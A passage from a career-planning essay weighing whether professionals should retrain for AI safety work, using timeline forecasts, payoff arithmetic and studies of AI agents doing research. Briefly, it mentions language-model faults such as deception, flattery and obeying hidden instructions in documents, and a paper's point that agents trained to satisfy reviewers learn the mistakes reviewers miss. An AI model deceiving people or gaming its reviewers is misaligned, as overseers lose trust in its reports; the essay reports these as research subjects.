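Three years of training would be pointless on half of these forecasts, but on the last it would be worthwhile even if it produced only a small gain. It would be a mistake to plan as if any one of these dates were certain, and most of the forecasters aren't certain of their own dates.

### Planning for several dates

In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, Todd described three scenarios for AI progress (Qureshi 2026). In the fastest, AGI arrives by 2029; in the slowest, progress stalls for decades; and the third falls in between. He argued that not everyone needs to bet on the fastest, because a new graduate and a senior official can do very different amounts of good in the next two years.

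The primer gives a reason to expect such a wide spread. AI has improved partly because companies have used ever more computing power and researchers. 80,000 Hours thinks this growth will become too expensive between 2028 and 2032, so roughly, either AGI arrives before then or progress slows a lot. If so, someone who reaches 2033 without AGI probably has many more years before it arrives, and long training is most valuable in those years.

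Suppose the lawyer thinks it equally likely that she has 3, 8 or 20 years. If she starts now, she will work for 10.3 years on average. If she trains for three years first, she will have 0, 5 or 17 years left, an average of 7.3. Training is better if r is above 1.41. If she had assumed exactly 8 years, the middle figure, she would have needed an r above 1.6, and if she had assumed 3, no r would have been high enough.

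The spread favours training for two reasons. First, the long case is 12 years longer than the middle one, while the short case is only five years shorter, so the average is higher than the middle. Second, a person can't lose more than all her working time. If the shortest case were one year instead of three, someone who started now would lose another two years of useful work, but someone in training would lose nothing more, because she would already have contributed nothing in the three-year case.

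That is little comfort to someone who trains and then finds that AGI was only three years away. Her work might have been especially valuable in that case, because there would be less time to prepare and fewer people in a position to help. If a year's work in the three-year case counts five times as much as a year's work in the others, she needs an r above 1.95. A single year of training is still fairly safe. It requires an r of 1.11 without the extra weight and 1.19 with it, so the primer's 30% is enough either way.

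Two people who agree on every forecast can still choose differently if one of them thinks work matters much more when advanced AI is only three years away. For example, someone might expect to be twice as useful after three years' training and think the 8-year and 20-year cases are equally likely. If she values every year of work equally, she should train unless she puts the chance of the three-year case above 73%. If she values each year in the three-year case five times as much as a year in the other cases, she should start work now once that chance is above 35%.

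Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, makes the fullest case for planning across many dates. Ord argues that well-informed people have disagreed for so long that nobody can justify a narrow range of dates. His median estimate is 2038 for the arrival of AI that doubles the speed of scientific progress and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years away.

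Ord also shows that people famous for short timelines are less certain than their reputations suggest. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at nearly all intellectual work, but he gave only a 27% chance of this happening by then. Ord read Kokotajlo's forecast as implying a 28% chance that such AI would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later than that.

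If those four periods correspond to 1.5, 4.5, 8.5 and 20 years of useful work, three years' training is worthwhile even on Kokotajlo's forecast, provided r is above about 1.5. That result depends almost entirely on the 24% chance of a late date. If the lawyer ignores the late case, because she thinks others will have solved the problem by then or because she cares only about the emergency, she needs an r of 2.5. Anyone justifying a long training should therefore be ready to say what they would do with it in the 2040s.

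Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect and that there is about a one-in-five chance transformative AI will arrive first, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He considers doctorates and major career changes similarly slow. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be her best option about half the time once she has allowed for timelines. The loss is larger for the lawyer, because training would also take up five of her 25 remaining working years. If the risk is the same each year, training would reduce her expected contribution by about 30%, and she would need an r of at least 1.42 to make up for it. For a 57-year-old, the same training would take up a larger share of the remaining working years.

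Ord argues that AI safety has few people now and will probably have more later, so a year's work today is worth more than a year's work in 2035. He thinks this is sometimes a stronger reason against long training than the risk of being too late. He also expects the world to change so much by then, with different leading companies and perhaps different core technology, that plans fitted closely to present conditions will work poorly. Nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models. If he is right, a career changer would do better to learn statistics and experimental design than the quirks of this year's models, and a lawyer would do better to learn how regulators obtain evidence than to memorise one state's reporting deadlines.

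### Working first and training later

A person who starts work now can still train later if there turns out to be time, but early years spent on training can't be recovered.

Suppose the lawyer takes a policy job now and, if AGI hasn't arrived after three years, leaves for three years' training. In the example where AGI arrives in 3, 8 or 20 years, this plan beats training immediately if r is below 1.5. If work in the three-year case counts five times as much, that threshold rises to 3.5, and few people could be confident that training would help them that much. By then she would also have learned from her colleagues whether the training was worth having.

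The plan depends on her getting useful work now, and it is harder on someone who would start a machine learning course at 60 than on someone who would start at 45. It doesn't help the orthodontist much. But for an experienced person with an offer, the plan is a stronger reason to postpone retraining than any particular forecast, because she doesn't need to know which scenario she is in.

### The call to spend 2027 on AI safety

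80,000 Hours became far more insistent in November 2026 that people switch to AI safety. In *It's still up to us in 2027*, Rodriguez, who hosts the organisation's podcast, asks listeners who could work on AI safety to make a plan within a week and apply for several jobs before Christmas. She used to answer "maybe" when friends asked whether they should switch. She now thinks humans could lose control of AI within 12 to 18 months, and she asks even people who work on malaria or factory farming to leave that work for now.

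Others had become more worried at about the same time. Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027. According to 80,000 Hours' *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Paul Christiano, who once funded Möhn's research, expects much faster progress in 2027 and 2028 as AI takes over AI research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks companies may be able to hand that research over to AI completely in 2027 or, if not, in 2028 or 2029.

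Rodriguez uses a calculation from Claire Zabel, who leads work on short timelines at the foundation Coefficient Giving, one of 80,000 Hours' largest funders. If someone has one year left and needs three months to learn the field, find a job and get up to speed, they will be useful for nine months. If they wait a month before starting, they lose one of those nine months, or 11% of the good they could have done.

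The 11% is calculated correctly, but it assumes that only one year is left. With eight years left, the loss from a month's delay is about 1%, and with twenty it is less than half that. Three months would also have been far too short for the urban planner. With a one-year deadline, he would have contributed only his volunteer and contract work.

80,000 Hours itself puts the chance of AGI by 2035 at only somewhat more than 50%, so it could easily come later. Rodriguez's advice is compatible with that estimate, because she is addressing people who think they might have only a year or two, and an unlikely emergency can still deserve most of a person's attention. But someone who resigns without an offer is betting heavily on the earliest date. If AGI doesn't come in 2027, they will be living on savings in a field where the urgency has created no more vacancies, although Rodriguez says that substantial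 funding is available for good projects.

The lawyer can follow most of the advice without making that bet. Applying for jobs in December, while she still has one, takes some evenings and would be sensible even if advanced AI were twenty years away. Zabel's list of what matters most also suits her fairly well: influencing AI companies from inside or outside, working on policy that can move very fast, and doing safety research that produces results quickly. Passing a state law requires people who can draft it this winter. A three-year retraining doesn't fit the list, though Rodriguez recommends short courses and side projects.

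People who are already halfway through training have a harder decision. They should count only the time that remains, because they can't recover the time they have spent. Someone with six months left of a two-year degree that will double her contribution should finish it if she expects to have more than a year before advanced AI arrives, and leave if she is sure she has less. Most people would fall between these cases, and could reasonably apply for jobs now and leave only if they get a good offer.

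### Work after AGI arrives

Useful work may continue after AGI arrives, although all these calculations assume that it ends then. 80,000 Hours expects the most important moments to come when companies or governments first deploy systems powerful enough to determine the course of the future. A person who helps decide how to deploy them might accomplish more in a month than in the previous five years. The primer adds that people will have more leverage by then, since each may be able to direct hundreds of AI workers. If this is right, people have more time for useful work than the forecasts suggest and the later part of it matters more, both of which favour preparation.

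Rodriguez takes nearly the opposite view, warning employees of AI companies that their voice matters only until AI can do their jobs. Ord also thinks transformative AI is likely to disrupt plans that come to fruition after it arrives.

The value of retraining depends partly on whether its benefit would last after AGI arrives. Suppose AGI arrives in three years and important work continues for two years after that. If a year's training makes someone 30% more productive for the remaining four years, she contributes the equivalent of 1.3 × 4 = 5.2 years of work, slightly more than the 5 she would have contributed by starting at once. But if AGI eliminates her advantage, she contributes 1.3 × 2 = 2.6 before it arrives and 2 afterwards, a total of 4.6, so starting at once would have been better. Giving more weight to the years after AGI makes training much more worthwhile in the first case, but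 doesn't help in the second, because the training makes her no more useful in those years.

Trust and legal authority seem likelier to remain useful than technical skill or legal knowledge. If an AI can do all intellectual work, skill at writing experiments would be worth little, and the AI might also know the law better than a lawyer does. But a minister who has to decide within a week whether to let a company deploy a new system will probably want advice from someone whose judgement she already trusts, and perhaps from someone with the legal authority to say no. People get into those positions by first working in governments and companies for some years. For a mid-career professional, the possibility that the most important work comes after AGI is therefore a better argument for taking a job near those decisions soon than for spending three years on a technical degree.

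## Whether AI will do the work a person retrains for

AI can take over part of a job long before it matches people at everything, so someone who spends two years learning machine learning may find that software already does much of what she learned. In safety research, AI agents can now write, run and debug programs. They have taken over far more of the programming than of the decisions about what to study.

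### Research with a score to improve

Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. These are Anthropic's figures about its own product, and an outside researcher disputed an earlier claim that the share had reached 90% in Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*

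Anthropic's engineers still set the goals and check the results, so AI writing 80% of the code doesn't mean it does 80% of the job. The company can now produce code faster than people can review it.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested AI agents on safety research. They chose ten faults found in language models, such as deception, flattery and obeying hidden instructions in a document. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing ways to retrain a small model, trying them and comparing scores on public safety tests. For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had not been told about.

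The human competitors were 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each had up to eight hours to devise a training method for one fault, and together they covered seven of the faults. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour each, five agents would cost roughly $130 for 6.4 hours, not counting the computers that trained the models. One researcher's eight hours cost up to $1,200.

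The contest favoured the agents. The researchers submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't call it a direct comparison. But they also started 30 runs from the researchers' ideas, and these did no better than 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction, so even an experienced person's suggestions may add little on problems like these.

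OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person in its research organisation worked.

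OpenAI measured these results itself, using an AI system to judge which tasks had succeeded. Even so, people had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and the system, like a human intern, needs someone who knows what the result should look like.

OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. If the lawyer began retraining in January 2027 and took the 18 to 30 months estimated earlier, she would finish between mid-2028 and mid-2029. OpenAI may miss its target, but she would be training for a job that one of the largest employers plans to automate before she can apply.

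### Research without a score

Agents did much worse when nobody gave them a number to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One was about the personalities that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data no longer resembles its training data. An agent had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 of credit for the AI model and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference.

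The agents did all the engineering. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, although nine of the 11 colleagues who made a prediction beforehand expected them to get stuck on errors. But the authors gave the papers scores of two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own. But they tested these on small or artificial datasets, gave up on the most ambitious hypotheses within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats. They also left more than half of their AI credit unspent.

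Two papers are a tiny sample. The markers knew an AI had written them, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A second run on one question, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the work with newer models, which may do better.

Chen and colleagues also used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't explain why their agents succeeded and Kirgis's failed. A difference in the tasks is a more likely explanation. Chen's agents could try something, see the score and try again, but Kirgis's agents had no score that could show when they had abandoned a good hypothesis too soon.

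People also chose the tests that Chen's agents worked on, and designing such tests still seems to require people. *Aligning Autoresearch*, published at the end of October 2026, looked at agents that create benchmarks and found that people still played a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas.

Unusually many questions in safety research can't be scored reliably. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that researchers can't release a dangerous model to see whether it misbehaves. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as its answers in a test, and people often misjudge such evidence. AI agents trained to satisfy human reviewers will tend to make the mistakes those reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues expect that in the early stages of automation, people will still make the most important of these judgements, including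 whether the evidence as a whole shows that a model is safe.

AI may eventually make them, though. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's move 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. At 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong move, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. A good researcher still had a clear lead in April, but the models had improved quickly in five months.

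### A worse investment or a cheaper way in

One conclusion from this evidence is that a career changer shouldn't spend long learning to build and run experiments. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) makes this argument most strongly. Africa works at the UK's AI Security Institute and marked one of the two papers that Kirgis's agents wrote. In March 2026 he expected that within 6 to 12 months AI would do nearly all fully specified technical work, such as running a standard set of tests on a new model. He advises against hiring or funding people mainly to do such work.

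Africa thinks the harder work is turning a vague worry into a precise question and deciding which questions matter. For example, a researcher has to define deception clearly enough to test for it, and be confident that the test measures the right thing. He doesn't expect AI to replace people's judgement on this within 18 months. But that forecast only covers March 2026 to September 2027, and someone who starts a two-year course now would finish after that.

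He guessed that AI might automate mathematical theory 6 to 12 months later than experimental work, which would give mathematicians a little longer. He based this partly on FrontierMath, where the best models could then solve about half the problems, excluding the hardest. AI has since reached the 94% mentioned earlier, so mathematicians may not get that extra time.

The length of training matters because a skill can lose value while someone is learning it. In a simple model where the skill's yearly value halves every h years, a person who takes t years to learn it misses a share 1 − 2^(−t/h) of its total value from today onwards.

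| Time to learn the skill | Value halves every year | Every two years | Every four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| 6 months | 29% | 16% | 8% |
| 1 year | 50% | 29% | 16% |
| 2 years | 75% | 50% | 29% |

Nobody has measured how fast the value of being able to program experiments is falling, or shown that it is falling steadily. If it halves every year, it would fall by half during the year that *How to be an AI safety research engineer* allows for study and job hunting, but by only about 11% during two months of study.

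AI could also make the field easier to enter. If agents do the engineering, a newcomer with good judgement can skip much of what she would once have had to learn. A virologist who needed an engineer to build her test of a model's dangerous knowledge might now ask an agent to build it, and spend her own time writing the questions and marking the answers. Todd (2025), in *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)*, thinks years of learning to code may have become less valuable, but a month or two may have become more valuable, because a person can quickly learn enough to make use of her other skills.

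This depends on what kind of judgement she has. Kirgis's agents chose unsuitable data and abandoned promising ideas, and a physicist who has spent ten years on noisy experiments would probably have noticed. One marker complained that an agent had tried a few methods and concluded that no method could work. A good litigator might have caught that mistake but wouldn't have known which experiment to run instead. Chen's results suggest that where a reliable score exists, agents may not need direction even from people who have worked in the field for years.

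A newcomer also needs a way to learn research judgement, which researchers have usually learned by running other people's experiments before choosing their own. Todd warns that AI is reducing the value of the entry-level jobs that used to train people for leadership. An organisation that saves money by giving this work to agents may later have nobody ready to lead.

So a short technical course could become more worthwhile and a long one less so. The disagreement matters most for people who hope to be hired as junior researchers. The employers MATS Research interviewed in late 2025 still mostly wanted people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of research. But most of the technical organisations expected people who start new lines of research to become more valuable within two years, as AI did more of the daily work.

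Todd generally advises caution about starting long training, such as a doctorate or medical school, because automation is moving quickly and its effects are hard to predict. He doesn't rule out one or two years of study. He thinks a longer programme can still make sense for people who can do useful work during it, expect slower progress in AI or have no good alternative. True expertise may become more valuable, but the standard for it will keep rising, so he recommends pursuing it only to people who can reach the front of their field fast enough and stay there.

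He wrote this in June 2025, when he estimated that AI could do programming tasks of up to about an hour. By early 2026, according to Anthropic, the best models could do tasks that take a person 12 hours. The one or two years he allowed now look generous for someone who would spend them learning to implement other people's ideas. They look more reasonable for a doctoral student who chooses her own questions and publishes useful work along the way.

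### What is left of the old profession

The lawyer's present skills may not be any safer. AI can summarise a statute or draft a contract clause, and much of the writing her profession relies on is available as training data. Todd expects AI to do more of the routine legal work and research, while senior lawyers review the important decisions and discuss them with clients. He calls his forecasts for particular professions total speculation, and they are now more than a year old.

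Partial automation doesn't always reduce employment. After cash machines arrived, American banks cut tellers per branch from 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and the total number of tellers rose for two decades before online banking reduced it. Todd told Qureshi that radiologists are still in demand although AI reads images well, because reading images takes only about a third of their time. A lawyer could make the same estimate for her own job by recording for a week how many hours she spends drafting and how many negotiating or advising.

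Some of the remaining work needs a person who can take responsibility. A company may use AI to draft its safety framework, but a regulator will still want a named person to answer for it. Officials may still prefer advice from people they already trust.

But customers don't always pay for a human, even when they would prefer one. Todd gives the example of weddings, where most people would prefer live musicians but play a recording because it costs much less. A small nonprofit might likewise prefer a lawyer's advice but settle for an AI system's. Laws that require a person to take responsibility for the work could preserve some jobs, but one person may then sign off on work that used to employ five.

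In operations, AI can already do much of the scheduling, bookkeeping and first drafts of job advertisements. Someone still has to decide whom to hire, settle a dispute between two researchers or tell a funder that a project has failed. Todd expects management in general to grow, though AI may thin out some middle managers. He also cites evidence that good managers of people are better at managing teams of AI agents. Africa suggests that his institute consider hiring people from management, or others who have thought hard about how to organise groups. An experienced manager may therefore become more useful to a research team once the team uses AI agents.

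Security work has changed faster. Anthropic reports that one of its models found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software within the first weeks of a defensive project. The main difficulty is now fixing flaws quickly enough. Specialists known for finding flaws have lost part of their advantage, while those who can decide which systems are most urgent and persuade several departments to install fixes quickly have probably gained.

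Todd expects government to have fewer jobs for civil servants who write research briefs and possibly more for senior officials. The people MATS Research interviewed also stressed a sense of political timing and relationships across party lines, and someone with 15 years in government probably already has both.

Todd expects white-collar professions to become more top-heavy, with junior staff under the most pressure. If he is right, a senior lawyer who retrains in machine learning gives up a senior position for a junior one just as AI takes over junior work. This is a stronger argument for using existing expertise than any claim that law is harder to automate than research.

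The argument doesn't help people whose long experience is mostly in routine work. A translator, or an accountant who handles only standard returns, may have to learn something new anyway. She would probably do better to move towards the parts of her field that involve clients and difficult decisions than to start in junior research. For a software engineer, the obvious step is to move from writing code to directing agents and checking their work.

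### What to watch in hiring

A shortage of junior posts is by itself weak evidence of automation, because organisations already have too few supervisors. If the number of supervisors grew and junior technical hiring still fell, that would be good evidence that AI agents were replacing beginners. If both junior and senior hiring fell, a lack of money would be a likelier cause.

It would be evidence that AI has made entry easier if employers hired more people with ten years in biology, physics or law but only a few months of machine learning, and those people produced useful research without extra supervision. Fellowships could show this early. If MATS marked down applicants from distant fields less than it did in summer 2026, and mentors rated those it admitted highly, that would suggest that outsiders were becoming productive faster.

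Work tests are another sign of which skills employers value. An employer that bans AI and asks candidates to write a program still values implementation, or at least uses it to measure ability. One that asks candidates to find the flaws in an AI agent's experiment is looking for judgement. If many employers switched to the second kind of test, and experienced people from other fields passed it, a long programming course would be hard to justify.

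Readers can make the same comparison for existing professions. If safety organisations double their research staff without hiring more lawyers or operations managers, AI may be doing the extra legal and operations work. If they hire fewer assistants but more senior people, the professions are becoming top-heavy, as Todd expects.

The two-year forecast that MATS Research's interviewees made in late 2025 can be checked at the end of 2027. MATS has not formally assessed how accurate its 2024 report on the same subject proved, so it is unclear how far to trust employers' predictions about their own hiring.

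A person who has to decide sooner could test her own judgement by giving an AI agent a modest research question, spending a weekend correcting its work, and asking a researcher to compare the two versions without being told which is which. If her corrections made the work clearly better, she may already have some of the judgement employers want. If she couldn't tell what was wrong with it, she would need much more than an AI assistant's help to become a researcher.
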